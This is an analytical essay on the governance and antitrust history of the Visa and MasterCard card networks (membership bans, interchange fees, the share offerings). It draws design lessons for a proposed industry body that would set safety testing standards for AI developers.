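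The loser of an important case could appeal, ultimately to the board. Arbitration was not completely binding, because a bank that still disagreed could sue the other bank in court. Most did not sue, probably because few disputed payments were worth a lawsuit.

From the start, the operating rules included penalties for breaking a rule, which was separate from losing a dispute. Under the 2007 bylaws, a committee of at least three directors, including the president, could find that a member had broken a rule. Fines followed a published schedule, and the penalty could include suspending the member's right to vote. The member could appeal to the full board, but needed a majority of all the voting directors to overturn the finding. Competitors therefore judged one another, although by then a committee of independent directors, rather than bankers, controlled the level of fees and fines.

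### How far Hock's account holds up

Hock explained the company's design through biology. In his autobiography he recalls asking, at the Sausalito hotel, whether an organization could grow from a few shared principles as a living thing grows from its genes. One principle was that nobody, "particularly management", should be able to dominate decisions. *Nine Young Bankers Who Changed America* (Sparks, 2017), an American Bankers Association profile, tells the story similarly and says the network gave all participants an equal voice and vote.

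It did not, since votes followed volume and most participating banks were not full members. Interbank had also adopted many of the same principles, perhaps for more practical reasons. Management did dominate, and several of the people Stearns interviewed described the first ten years as a dictatorship under Hock. Russell said Hock had split the big banks into different groups on the board. Russell also said he had learned from Hock to keep the board large and put rival banks on the same committees, so that they would accomplish little and leave management in charge. The banks put up with this partly because Hock's staff had automated authorization and settlement and made a money-losing business profitable.

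Hock's best-known story is about the international company. Bank of America still controlled the foreign licences, which covered fifteen countries by late 1972. The foreign banks had much the same complaints as the American ones and asked Hock to help them organize. After two years of negotiation they still disagreed about whether to admit every qualified bank, because each had held exclusive rights in its own country or region and did not want to share the card with local competitors.

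By Hock's account, he took the representatives to dinner in Sausalito after a last failed meeting and gave each a pair of cufflinks. One carried the Latin for "the will to succeed" and the other for "the grace to compromise". He told them the cufflinks would remind them for life of what they had achieved or failed to achieve, and the next morning they agreed on everything.

Stearns confirmed from other sources that the dinner and the cufflinks were real. But Russell remembered that the banks accepted open membership only after deciding that newcomers would pay higher fees, to compensate the existing members for building the system in their countries. Stearns did not interview the representatives and leaves open how much the cufflinks mattered. The higher fees seem the more likely reason, because they addressed the objection.

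The international company, Ibanco, began in June 1974. American banks produced the vast majority of its volume but had a minority of the board seats. No country or region could outvote the rest, though each had enough votes to block policies that would harm it. National groups could add their own rules if these did not conflict with the international ones.

### How an AI body could start

The licensees accepted binding rules only after they had lost a great deal of money, but AI developers may not need a shared loss first. Interbank's members came together because they were competing with BankAmericard and none of them could offer a national card alone. The licensees' losses explain only why Bank of America gave up control of a national network that it already had.

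Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Bank of America's position than to the licensees', since each can sell its models without the others. The closest they came to a shared loss in 2026 was the government's intervention that summer over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Companies would have reason to join a standards body that could prevent more interventions, but only while they expected more. A serious accident would give them a stronger reason to cooperate, but the body's purpose is to prevent accidents.

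Bank of America's temporary seats seem worth copying. SAFA's founders could take extra seats at the launch and agree in advance on when to give them up. They would need few seats to protect themselves. If changing the charter took 80 percent of the board, three founders with one seat each could together block a change on any board of up to 14 members. Outsiders who wanted to remove that veto would have to insist on a larger board or a lower threshold.

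Open admission would probably be a harder concession. The foreign banks agreed to it only in return for compensation, and AI developers could similarly have later members repay part of the cost of building the tests. The fee would have to be modest, because a high one would support the complaint that the leading companies were forming a cartel.

Voting by volume would work badly in an industry body for AI. Card volume was a reasonable measure of what a bank contributed to the network and what it would lose if the network failed. An AI developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and votes based on it would give the most power to the companies with the most to lose from a strict rule. Giving developers equal votes and having independent directors outnumber them would avoid this.

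The promise to obey future rules is the part of Visa's agreement that an AI body would most need to copy. Developers will not want to bind themselves to tests nobody has written yet, especially when competitors will help write them. But tests for frontier models go out of date within months. If each new test needed every member's signature, a developer could block it by refusing to sign, as the BankAmericard licensees did.

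## Visa and MasterCard's membership bans in court

Worthen Bank sued National BankAmericard in 1971 over the new bylaw that stopped Worthen from also belonging to Interbank. Over the next three decades, Visa and MasterCard defended several membership bans in court. The courts let Visa refuse to admit a competitor, but ruled that neither network could stop its own members from working with one.

### Worthen Bank and the ban on joining both networks

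The 1971 rule, bylaw 2.16, barred a Class A bank from issuing another national card or signing up merchants for it. A bank that did so lost its Class A status. Class B banks, the agents that only signed up merchants, could work for both networks, and more than 900 did. Worthen therefore had to choose one network, while a smaller local bank could offer merchants both cards. Bennett Katz of Visa later testified that this was Worthen's complaint, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Visa U.S.A. Inc* (2001).

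Worthen asked the trial court to condemn the rule per se, which would make the rule's effects irrelevant. Worthen could therefore concede almost everything about them. For this motion only, it accepted that the network had acted in good faith, that the rule promoted competition between the two networks, and that without it they would eventually merge. It even conceded that its own real aim was a monopoly of the bank card business in Arkansas. The trial court still ruled for Worthen in July 1972, classing the rule as a group boycott, in which competitors agree to refuse to deal with somebody.

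The Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in *Worthen Bank & Trust Company v. National Bankamericard Incorporated* (1973). The Justice Department, which the court had asked for its opinion, also urged reversal. In the older boycott cases, the members could have done business separately. Lumber retailers, for example, had blacklisted wholesalers who sold directly to the retailers' customers, but each retailer could sell lumber without the others' help. No bank could issue a national credit card alone, so some rules protecting the banks' cooperation might be reasonable, and only a trial could show whether this one was.

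The judges also suggested that the rule might be too broad, because it stopped a bank that was only an agent in one network from issuing cards in the other, and because it covered new national networks as well as Interbank. At a trial, National BankAmericard would have had to show why a narrower rule would not have been enough.

### The Justice Department refuses to clear the ban

National BankAmericard extended the rule to agent banks instead of narrowing it. This removed the unequal treatment Worthen had complained about, but it restricted thousands more banks. The network then asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, which would state whether the department intended to challenge the plan.

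In October 1975 the department declined to approve it. The department objected mainly to the ban on signing up merchants for both networks, which could make it harder to start a new bank card system and could reduce competition among banks. It did "not have the same criticism" of the ban on issuing both cards. It added that its views applied only to the market at the time, and that it might still sue if circumstances changed.

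The letter did not order the network to do anything, and it left room to keep half the ban. National BankAmericard tried letting banks sign up merchants for both networks while still issuing only one card, but soon found this impractical and dropped the whole ban. In February 1977 the network, by then called Visa, went back to the department, worried that banks were starting to run and market the two cards together. Officials replied that competition between banks mattered most, and that competition between the networks should be put at risk if one of them had to be.

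Within a year, 20 of the 25 largest commercial banks issued both cards, and banks that issued both produced almost 70 percent of Visa's sales volume. MasterCard was happy with this because Visa was growing into the larger network, and many banks might have issued only Visa cards if forced to choose.

### Sears tries to join Visa

Sears, the department store company, launched the Discover card in 1985 to compete with Visa, MasterCard and American Express. Sears owned the whole Discover network, just as American Express owned its own. In 1988 Greenwood Trust, the Sears bank that issued Discover, applied to join Visa. Visa's board responded by adopting bylaw 2.06, which barred any applicant that issued Discover cards, American Express cards or any other card the board considered competitive. The board then rejected the application.

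Sears found another way into Visa in 1990, when it bought the assets of MountainWest, a failed savings and loan association in Sandy, Utah, from a federal agency. The assets included a Visa membership. Sears planned to use it to issue a national Visa card called Prime Option, which would charge 9.9 percent interest for two months and 15.9 percent afterwards, and ordered 1.5 million cards. Visa discovered the plan by accident, cancelled the printing and invoked its bylaw, and Sears sued.

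A jury found for Sears. The trial judge let the verdict stand, although he said he would have reached the opposite conclusion. The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the verdict in *SCFC ILC, Inc. v. Visa USA, Inc.* (1994), also known as the MountainWest case.

Both sides had agreed before the trial that the relevant market was general-purpose charge cards, in which card issuers competed. Visa issued no cards, and none of its roughly 6,000 members was dominant. The Tenth Circuit calculated that the largest, Citicorp, had 21.9 percent of the market. It seems to have divided where it should have multiplied, since the trial court had put Citicorp's share at 11.4 percent, but the correct figure would have supported its conclusion even better. Sears's economist pointed out that Visa's and MasterCard's members together held 72 percent of the market, and argued that making a rule for all of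 Visa's members was itself a use of market power. The court answered that every joint venture makes rules, so the question was whether this rule had raised prices or reduced the number of cards. It found no evidence of either.

Visa argued that Sears wanted a free ride, because it had chosen to compete against Visa's brand and computer systems and now wanted to profit from them. Sears might also have won a seat on Visa's board and seen confidential plans. Sears replied that Visa admitted everybody else, and that a payment network becomes more useful as it grows. But Sears already issued more cards than any other company, and it could have offered the same low-cost card under the Discover name. The court judged the bylaw by its effects, so evidence that one director had voted for it to discourage price competition made no difference.

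Sears had a better argument that the bylaw would discourage future competitors. The president of Dean Witter, the Sears subsidiary behind Discover, testified that Sears would not have launched the card if it had known that doing so would disqualify it from Visa. Nobody had launched another such card since Visa adopted the bylaw. However, the bylaw was probably not the main obstacle. Visa's chief executive later estimated that a new network would cost more than $1 billion, and both AT&T and Citibank studied the idea and decided it would not be profitable.

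### The claim that shared governance dulled competition

By the 1990s, most directors of Visa and MasterCard came from banks that issued large numbers of both cards. No bank could sit on both boards, but a director of one network could work for a bank that earned a great deal from the other. In October 1998 the Justice Department sued both networks, claiming first that these directors had little reason to approve anything that would take business from their banks' other card.

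Judge Barbara Jones tried the case without a jury over 34 days in the summer of 2000. She heard 37 witnesses in person and admitted depositions from 122 more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States (Final Version)* (2002). The government cited smart cards, encryption for internet payments, advertising and premium cards as examples of weak competition between the networks. Judge Jones accepted only that the networks had once avoided naming each other in their advertisements, a practice they had ended years earlier.

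The government's main example was smart cards, which carry a computer chip. It argued that MasterCard would have introduced them in the 1980s if it had been truly competing with Visa. But consultants told MasterCard in 1987 that the change would cost its members $1.3 billion, and that MasterCard would lose at least $200 million if it went ahead alone worldwide. They thought a joint launch with Visa would be profitable, but a second firm then concluded that even this would lose money, mainly because merchants would need new terminals. The expected losses explained MasterCard's decision not to go ahead, without any need for a conflict of interest.

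The government's main witness was John Elliott, who had run MasterCard's smart card project and blamed its failure on the directors' conflicts of interest. American Express had paid him $504,000 for a year of consulting, during which he took part in one meeting and two phone calls with the Justice Department. Judge Jones found his testimony on smart cards "wholly unreliable". The government's own economist, Michael Katz, conceded that no direct evidence linked shared governance to MasterCard's decision on smart cards.

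She did not conclude that the overlap between the networks was harmless, but she thought any slowing of innovation was at least as likely to come from the same banks issuing both cards as from who sat on the boards. That was already changing, because in the previous three years most of the largest issuers had signed "dedication" agreements to promote only one network's cards to new customers. The government lost the claim and did not appeal.

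### The government's change of position

In the 1970s the Justice Department refused to clear Visa's ban on dual membership, and the large banks then joined both networks. Two decades later the department sued over the boards that resulted. J. O. Elmer of Wells Fargo, who had helped to found Interbank, had predicted much of this in an affidavit for the Worthen case. He wrote that the major banks would have less reason to maintain two competing networks if they issued both cards.

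The department's two positions did not strictly contradict each other. It had warned in 1975 that its view might change with the market, and in 1998 it did not object to banks issuing both cards. Katz thought issuing both was good for competition on balance, and that the harm came only from letting those banks govern. But the biggest issuers in a member-owned network will usually expect to govern, and when most of them issue both cards, it is hard to fill a board with people who care about only one network.

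The government's proposed remedy departed sharply from its earlier position. For ten years, it would have required any bank on either network's board or governing committees to issue all its new cards on that network, and eventually to keep at least 80 percent of its card volume there. For the banks that ran Visa, this would have revived much of the ban that the department had refused to clear in 1975.

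### The ban on American Express and Discover cards

The second claim in the 1998 suit concerned exclusivity rules. Under a 1991 Visa bylaw, a bank automatically lost its membership if it issued Discover or American Express cards, or any other card that the board considered competitive. MasterCard adopted a similar policy in 1996, after American Express had begun looking for banks to issue its cards. Each network still let its members issue the other's cards.

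Either rule alone would have done much less damage. A bank could have left one network, issued American Express cards and kept its business with the other. With both rules in place, it had to give up both networks, which together handled 73 percent of the dollar volume on credit and charge cards. No bank in the continental United States did so. Banco Popular issued American Express cards in Puerto Rico, where the rules did not apply. Judge Jones found that Banco Popular, Advanta and Bank One would have issued them on the mainland without the rules. Advanta had expected to issue more than three million.

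Visa and MasterCard replied that the rules had harmed two competitors but not competition, because American Express and Discover could reach customers without the banks. They said American Express was already the largest card issuer in the country by sales volume, and Discover the fifth largest. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because the networks also competed to sell their services to banks. They offered large banks millions of dollars in discounts and other incentives, and banks used the competing offers to negotiate better terms. The rules limited this competition to two networks instead of four. They also prevented products that needed both a bank and an outside network, such as an American Express card linked to a customer's bank account.

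The networks compared their rules to Coca-Cola telling the trucking companies that deliver its drinks not to carry Pepsi, an arrangement that courts usually allow. The judges answered that Coca-Cola is one company, whereas the networks' member banks had agreed with one another not to gain an advantage by issuing American Express cards.

The networks' main defence was that they needed loyal members to work well, and that American Express would break up their fragile associations by luring away the best banks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* acknowledged in 2004 that courts often uphold rules that stop partners from competing with their own joint venture. But these rules let a Visa bank issue as many MasterCards as it liked, although MasterCard was Visa's largest competitor. They also allowed Diners Club, which belonged to Citicorp, the largest issuer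 of Visa and MasterCard cards. At the time of Visa's 1991 bylaw, Diners Club had about the same worldwide volume as Discover. The rules were therefore a poor test of loyalty to Visa or MasterCard, but they kept out the two large networks that banks did not control. Banks abroad had issued American Express cards for years without harming Visa or MasterCard there.

Judge Jones ordered both networks to repeal the rules and never to adopt similar ones. She also let banks that signed up with American Express or Discover cancel their dedication agreements, since repeal would have achieved little if most large banks remained tied to one network. The Second Circuit affirmed her decision in September 2003, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2004.

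American Express and Discover then sued for damages. Visa settled with American Express in 2007 for up to $2.25 billion, and MasterCard settled with it in 2008 for up to $1.8 billion. Later in 2008 the two networks agreed to pay Discover a combined $2.75 billion, bringing the total to as much as $6.8 billion. American Express had also sued several of the banks. The law firm Robins Kaplan had warned banks that they could be sued while the government's case was on appeal. Under US antitrust law, each participant in an illegal agreement can be liable for all the damage the agreement caused, and cannot make the others pay their share.

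### Why Visa beat Sears and lost to the government

| | Sears's case | The government's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule did | Kept the owner of a competing network out of Visa | Stopped members from issuing cards for outside networks |
| Market examined | Issuing cards, with thousands of competitors | Network services, with four competitors |
| Evidence of harm | None that the appeals court accepted | Banks that wanted to issue American Express cards but could not |
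| Visa's justification | Preventing a free ride, accepted | Loyalty, rejected |

The outcomes of the two cases depended largely on how the market was defined. Sears had agreed to a market in which Visa did not compete, so it could hardly prove that Visa dominated that market. In the government's case, Katz asked what would happen if all the networks raised their fees by 10 percent. These fees made up less than 2 percent of the cost of issuing cards, so an issuer's total costs would rise by less than 0.2 percent, against profit margins of about 26 percent. Banks would pay the increase and keep issuing cards, which meant that network services were a market of their own. Visa could not easily dispute this, because it had argued against Sears that competition between networks was what mattered, and Judge Jones quoted that argument.

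Sears might have done better if the court had analyzed a different market, but it probably still would have lost. Admitting Sears would have added one more issuer to the thousands Visa already had, not a new network. It might even have weakened competition between networks by giving Discover's owner a stake in Visa's success. Repealing the exclusivity rules, by contrast, let two more networks compete for the banks' business. Visa and MasterCard told the Supreme Court that the two rulings conflicted. The government answered that a network may control who uses its own brand but not which other brands its members use, which seems right.

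### Who should be able to join an AI standards body

Visa's victory over Sears would give SAFA some freedom to refuse applicants, as long as developers can do without it. The Tenth Circuit found Sears's case different from two older ones in which the Supreme Court had ordered joint ventures to open up to competitors. In one, a group of railroads controlled the bridge and terminal that their competitors needed to serve St. Louis. In the other, the Associated Press ran a news service that outsiders could not duplicate, and let a member veto the admission of a local competitor. A developer can currently sell its models without SAFA, much as Sears could sell Discover cards without Visa. If federal agencies began to buy only from developers that met SAFA's standards, as Thomas has suggested for a voluntary body, a developer that SAFA refused to assess would be in a position closer to that of the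 excluded railroads.

SAFA should publish its admission criteria before anyone applies. Visa wrote its bylaw in response to a competitor's application, named two companies in it and let the board add others at will. Visa eventually won in court, but only after a jury ruled against it. Criteria such as how capable a developer's models are and whether the developer will submit to tests would be easier to defend, especially if independent directors applied them. They would also help answer Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel.

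A ban on joining other schemes would be harder to justify. A SAFA member might also want to follow a foreign government's testing programme, or a standard written by open-weight developers. The best argument for a ban is that members could leak SAFA's secret tests, but a duty of confidentiality like National BankAmericard's would address that more directly. A rule against doing business with developers that SAFA had not certified would be riskier still, because competitors would be agreeing on whom to deal with.

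Shared ownership is a more immediate problem for AI than it was for cards. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while competing with it, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an investor could vote against penalizing a company it partly owns, or against a test that the company would fail. The government's defeat on shared governance is little reassurance, because it lost for failing to prove that the directors' conflicts had changed any important decision. This would be even harder to prove in a standards body, where the harm might be that a test was never proposed.

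SAFA could require members to disclose their holdings in one another and to stay out of decisions about companies they partly own. It could also give companies linked by a large holding a single vote on charter changes. If changes needed 80 percent of the board and Google and Anthropic shared a vote, the three founders could block a change only on a board of up to 9 members, instead of 14. Anthropic could fairly object that a minority investor does not necessarily control how a company votes. Keeping investors out of decisions about companies they partly own would burden members less and deal with the most obvious conflicts.

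## Setting a common fee: the interchange cases

Late in 1971 National BankAmericard's board set a single interchange fee for all members, replacing the formula that acquirers had exploited. The common fee was a default, because two banks could still agree on a different fee and bypass the network's settlement system. Merchants still call the common fee price fixing. Their main lawsuit against Visa, MasterCard and the large banks began in 2005 and was still unresolved in November 2026.

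### The banks' argument for one fee

Visa had to defend the fee in the 1980s against NaBanco, a company that processed card payments for acquirers. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. A national card is useful only if every merchant in the network accepts every bank's card.
2. An acquirer that has paid a merchant can collect the money from only one bank, the issuer. The two banks therefore need to know the terms before the sale.
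3. Negotiating those terms bank by bank would be impractical and unstable, and would lead to higher fees.
4. Issuers have costs that cardholders do not fully cover, such as unpaid debts and several weeks of free credit. If nobody helped with these costs, issuers would offer fewer cards and acquirers would lose business too.
5. The network therefore has to set a fee in advance, which acquirers pay to issuers.

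Visa had more than 13,000 members in 1983, and about 14 percent of them issued cards. If each issuer had negotiated with every other bank, the members would have needed about 22 million agreements. An issuer could also have demanded a very high fee from a small acquirer, because the acquirer had to accept its cards whatever the fee.

This is a good argument for fixing the terms in advance, but it does not show that the fee has to be above zero. The network could have required issuers to pay the full amount of every sale, as American banks do with checks. Bankers call this clearing "at par." Lloyd Constantine, who led the merchants' lawyers in a later suit over debit cards, writes that PIN debit payments also cleared at par in the early 1990s, except on a few regional networks that paid merchants to take the cards. However, a debit card draws on money already in the customer's account, so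 the issuer lends nothing. The case for a fee is stronger for credit cards, and depends on how much of the issuers' costs cardholders would be willing to pay themselves.

### The merchants' argument

Merchants object to the fee in combination with the networks' other rules. *Boyd Gaming*, a complaint by a casino company and other merchants, formally *Boyd Gaming Corporation et al v. Visa Inc. et al* (2020), lists the main ones. The reasoning is as follows:

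1. Issuers are separate businesses that compete for cardholders.
2. Through the network, they agree on the fee that each of them will collect from a sale.
3. The "Honor All Cards" rule obliges a merchant that takes one bank's Visa card to take every bank's. An issuer that charges the full default fee therefore loses no sales, and has no reason to offer a merchant less.
4. Other rules stop merchants from adding a surcharge for expensive cards, so customers have no reason to choose a cheaper one.
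5. Acquirers pass the fee on to merchants. The default therefore works as a minimum price for accepting cards.

The two sides disagree more about what would replace the fee than about how the system works. The rule that makes the card useful everywhere also stops merchants from bargaining with individual banks. Competition between the networks does not solve the merchants' problem and may make it worse, because the fee is income for issuers and a network can attract them by raising it.

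### NaBanco v. Visa

NaBanco's complaint was narrower. It could not join Visa because it was ineligible for federal deposit insurance, so it worked on behalf of acquirers that were members. It competed for merchants with banks that also issued cards. When such a bank's own cardholder shopped at one of its own merchants, no interchange fee was due because no second bank was involved. NaBanco said this let the banks charge merchants a lower discount than it could afford.

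An example with invented sales figures suggests that the advantage was smaller than it looked. Suppose the fee is 1.95 percent, its original level, and a bank's own cardholders make $40 of every $100 in card sales at a shop. If the bank signs up the shop at a discount of 1.5 percent, it collects $1.50 and pays other issuers $1.17, which leaves 33 cents. If NaBanco signs up the shop instead, the bank still earns 78 cents in interchange fees on its cardholders' $40. Leaving aside the cost of serving the shop, the bank gains by signing it up only if the discount is above 1.95 percent, and NaBanco also makes money only above that rate. The bank might still undercut NaBanco to win the shop's deposits. But the example supports the merchants' broader complaint, because the card business alone gives neither competitor a reason to set a discount below the fee.

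NaBanco asked the courts to hold the fee illegal per se. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, refused in *National Bancard Corporation v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (1986). Judge Henderson's opinion relied on a 1979 Supreme Court case about composers who licensed their music jointly for a single price. The joint licence was literally price fixing, but thousands of composers could hardly have negotiated with every user of every song, and the licence was a product that none of them could offer alone. Henderson thought the same was true of a card that merchants everywhere would accept.

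Not all the precedents supported that conclusion. Since 1979 the Supreme Court had ruled against beer wholesalers who agreed to stop giving retailers credit, and doctors who agreed on maximum fees. Henderson conceded that the later cases had left no clear standard. He also accepted that if banks could negotiate individually without endangering the system, a common fee would be illegal per se.

The trial judge had upheld the fee under the rule of reason on two grounds, and the Eleventh Circuit accepted both. One was that Visa had no market power, because it handled 5 percent or less of all payments, including those made by cash and check. The Second Circuit weakened that ground in the government's later case against the exclusivity rules, when it accepted that cash and checks were not close substitutes for credit cards. In that narrower market, Visa looked far more powerful.

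The other ground was that the fee's benefits outweighed its harm. Henderson thought neither side would exploit the other because the banks on Visa's board both paid and received the fee. But about 86 percent of the members only signed up merchants and had no vote, and the merchants who ultimately paid the fee had no seat on the board.

### The 2003 settlement and the merchants' class action

Retailers led by Wal-Mart had more success attacking the Honor All Cards rule, which required a shop that took Visa credit cards to take Visa's debit cards too. In 1996 they sued over these debit cards, which ran on the credit card networks and cost merchants much more than debit cards with a PIN. The networks told the Supreme Court that they could owe about $100 billion. Robins Kaplan warned that merchants might try to collect from the member banks, since even a fraction of that was probably more than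 the networks had.

Visa and MasterCard settled in the spring of 2003, just before the trial. Visa agreed to pay about $2 billion and MasterCard about $1 billion, spread over ten years. They also cut their debit fees for a few months and let merchants refuse debit cards while still taking credit cards. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the rule was legal. Merchants that took credit cards still had to accept those of every bank.

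The class action that began in 2005 challenged the credit card fee and the rules around it. It has produced four settlements so far.

| Settlement | Main terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Up to $7.25 billion, plus rule changes | An appeals court overturned it in 2016 |
| 2018, for past losses | About $5.5 billion | Approved in 2019; payments began in 2026 |
| 2024, for future fees and rules | About $30 billion in projected savings | The judge rejected it as too small |
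| 2025, for future fees and rules | $38 billion in projected savings | Preliminary approval in June 2026 |

The 2012 settlement failed because the lawyers who negotiated it had a conflict of interest. Merchants that had taken cards between 2004 and 2012 received money, while merchants that would take them later received mainly rule changes. The same lawyers represented both groups, according to NAFCU, a credit union trade association, and could have won more money for one group by giving up the other's claims.

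Even the settlement that survived has paid merchants slowly. *Visa-mastercard payouts inch forward* (Dautner, 2026) reports that by June 30, 2026 the administrator had paid out $418.9 million and still held $5.17 billion. About 13,000 businesses had more than one claimant, and a retired judge was working through the disputes. Consumers have received no such payments. In November 2026, *Appeals Court Sides With Visa, Mastercard, Major Banks In Interchange Fee Lawsuit* (Cedar News, 2026) reported that a group suing under California law had lost its appeal because it had not established a right to sue.

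The 2025 settlement would lower interchange fees by 0.1 percentage point for five years and cap those on standard consumer cards at 1.25 percent for eight. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026), a merchants' group put the two networks' American fees at $118.8 billion in 2025, or 2.36 percent of sales on average. At that volume, the 0.1-point cut would save merchants about $5 billion a year, or $25 billion over five years. The rest of the estimated $38 billion in savings presumably comes from growth in card sales and from the cap. Merchants would receive no cash. Law360's *$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval* values the same agreement at $200 billion, so the valuation depends heavily on what is counted.

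Merchants could also choose which of three categories to accept: commercial cards, premium consumer cards and standard consumer cards. The court received more than a thousand objections, including from Walmart and the National Retail Federation. Objectors complained that premium cards would stay expensive and that a shop still could not refuse a particular bank's cards. The second complaint matters more, because banks issuing cards in the same category would still have no reason to undercut each other. Refusing every premium card is a risky way for a shop to bargain because so many customers want the rewards.

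Judge Brian Cogan held the final hearing on November 16, 2026, and ended it without a decision, according to Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*. If he rejects the settlement, the case could go to trial in 2027.

### The European Commission's case against MasterCard

The European Commission ruled in December 2007 that MasterCard's default fees for cross-border payments restricted competition between acquirers, because they set a minimum for what merchants paid. It gave MasterCard six months to withdraw them. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in *MasterCard v Commission* in September 2014.

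MasterCard argued, much as Visa had in NaBanco, that a card system could not work without a common fee. Henderson had compared the common fee with individual negotiations between thousands of banks. The European courts instead compared it with a rule requiring issuers to pay the full amount unless the two banks had agreed otherwise beforehand. Under that rule, an issuer could not hold up a payment to demand a fee, and banks would not need millions of contracts. The Court of Justice added that a restriction is not necessary merely because the system would be harder to run or less profitable without it.

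The European answer seems better on this point because it deals with the problem that NaBanco's judges thought only a fee could solve. It does not prove that a fee of zero would be best for everyone, since cardholders might pay more or receive fewer rewards, and some banks might issue fewer cards. The EU settled the matter in 2015 with a law that capped interchange fees on most consumer cards at 0.2 percent for debit and 0.3 percent for credit.

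### Why MasterCard and Visa sold shares to the public

Banks no longer controlled MasterCard by the time of the Commission's decision, because it had sold shares to the public in May 2006. The banks kept a minority of the shares, with no general voting rights, and could elect only a few directors. Visa combined most of its regional companies in 2007 and sold shares in March 2008, raising about $18 billion in what was then the largest public offering in American history. Visa Europe's member banks owned it until 2016.

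Litigation was a major reason for both changes, and probably the main one for MasterCard. MasterCard told investors that many of the legal challenges it faced were aimed partly at its ownership and control by banks. A network independent of the banks could argue that the fee it set was its own business decision and no longer an agreement among competitors. MasterCard also planned to spend some of the money it raised on its legal defense. But the banks had other reasons to sell, since the change turned memberships they could not trade into valuable shares and gave the networks easier access to capital.

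Visa also put $3 billion of the proceeds from its offering into an account to pay for lawsuits over the old rules. If that was not enough, it could add more money and reduce the value of the shares that its American member banks still held. This partly protected new shareholders from the cost of rules that the banks had made before the offering.

### Old rules after the banks gave up control

The share sales did not have the legal effect the networks hoped for. EU law prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms and anticompetitive decisions by "associations of undertakings", meaning groups of firms. MasterCard said that in 2006 it had stopped being such an association. The Court of Justice disagreed, even though the banks no longer set the fee themselves, because they still made important decisions about the system in Europe and had a common interest with MasterCard in high fees.

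An American court reached a similar result in a case about cash machines. Visa and MasterCard barred machine operators from charging customers more for a withdrawal through their networks than through a competing network. The operators claimed they kept between 6 and 29 cents of the interchange fee on a domestic Visa or MasterCard withdrawal, and up to 50 cents on some other networks. An operator might therefore have wanted to charge $2.00 for a Visa withdrawal and $1.75 for one on a cheaper network, but the rule prevented it. Operators and customers sued, arguing that the rule protected Visa and MasterCard from cheaper competitors.

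The banks had adopted the rule when they owned the networks. Visa and MasterCard replied that any agreement among the banks had ended with the share sales, and that each company now imposed the rule independently. Judge Wilkins (2015), in *Sam Osborn, et al v. Visa Inc., et al*, rejected this argument for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. To withdraw from a conspiracy, a company has to act against the conspiracy's purpose and let the other participants know. The plaintiffs alleged that the banks had kept issuing the cards, followed the rule at their own machines and kept shares that gained from it.

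The ruling only decided whether the case could proceed, so the judges assumed the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. Other courts had been stricter. Competition Policy International (2016) notes that on very similar facts the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled that owning a network, sitting on its board and following its rules did not amount to a conspiracy. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the disagreement. In Visa's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2016), the networks pointed out that independent operators had also joined and obeyed the rules, just as the banks had. But according to SCOTUSblog's *Visa, Inc. v. Osborn*, the Court dismissed the appeal in November 2016 without deciding it, after the networks changed their argument.

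The later results were mixed. In 2024, Visa and MasterCard agreed to pay $197.5 million to one group of customers. Law360's *Visa, Mastercard Get ATM Fee Antitrust Case Tossed* reports that a federal judge in Washington later dismissed a long-running class action by ATM owners. Even where the networks won, they had spent years defending a rule written by owners who had since given up control.

### What an AI body should leave to its members

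SAFA would not need anything like the interchange fee, because developers do not have to pay each other whenever a customer uses a model. It can leave the price of models out of its rules. It would have to charge for its own tests and certificates, but its staff could set those charges to cover costs. Members should not agree on what to pay outside auditors, since that would also fix a price.

Release dates and output are harder to avoid. The ATM Industry Association (2016), which represents competing operators of cash machines, told the Supreme Court that it avoids discussing members' competitive decisions and sets no rules intended to affect them. SAFA could not go that far, because a useful safety standard will sometimes delay a product, but it can control how its standards cause delays. If every model has to pass a 30-day test, each developer still decides when to submit its model and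 gains by being ready first. SAFA's staff would learn about release plans from these submissions and should not share them with other members.

A rule on the pace of development, by contrast, would restrict output directly, whether members agreed to limit the size of their training runs or to release nothing before a certain date. Antitrust law treats such agreements most harshly, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who want to slow down together, as some of their leaders have proposed, would face the same objection.

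SAFA's founders could answer with a version of Visa's argument, that the scheme cannot work without some common terms. A developer can lose customers by testing for longer, so each may be willing to test properly only if the others have to do the same. This is a serious argument for a minimum testing period, but it is weaker than Visa's in one respect, because developers, unlike the banks, already have products they can sell alone. They cannot separately produce a certificate that customers trust across companies. Such a certificate requires common tests and definitions, and perhaps a minimum testing time, but not a common price or a limit on how fast anyone trains the next model.

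Pacing might still be the most valuable thing such a body could do. If so, the founders would do better to seek government permission for it separately than to put it in the same rulebook as the tests. A court could then strike down the limit on training with less risk to everything else.

The founders should also plan for giving up control. If an independent board takes over, it should review the rules it inherits and vote on each one again, instead of letting them continue by default. This would not remove liability for past conduct, but it would make it harder to argue that the founders' original agreement was still in force. The founders could also promise, as Visa's banks in effect did, to pay for lawsuits over the rules they wrote. Otherwise prospective members would have good reason not to join until the first lawsuits were over.

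## Nacha's bank-transfer rules: ballots, audits and fines

American banks gave up control of Visa and MasterCard, but they still vote on the rules for direct deposits and automatic bill payments. These payments travel over the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, which carried 35.2 billion of them in 2025, worth $93 trillion, according to *Financial Plumbing*, published by samlaf on a personal website. Nacha, an association of financial institutions and regional payments associations, writes the rules. Two operators, the Federal Reserve's FedACH and The Clearing House's Electronic Payments Network, move the money. Large banks own The Clearing House. *Payment Network Governance* (Awrey, Macey and Zhang, 2024) counts about 5,500 institutions on FedACH and 450 on the Electronic Payments Network.

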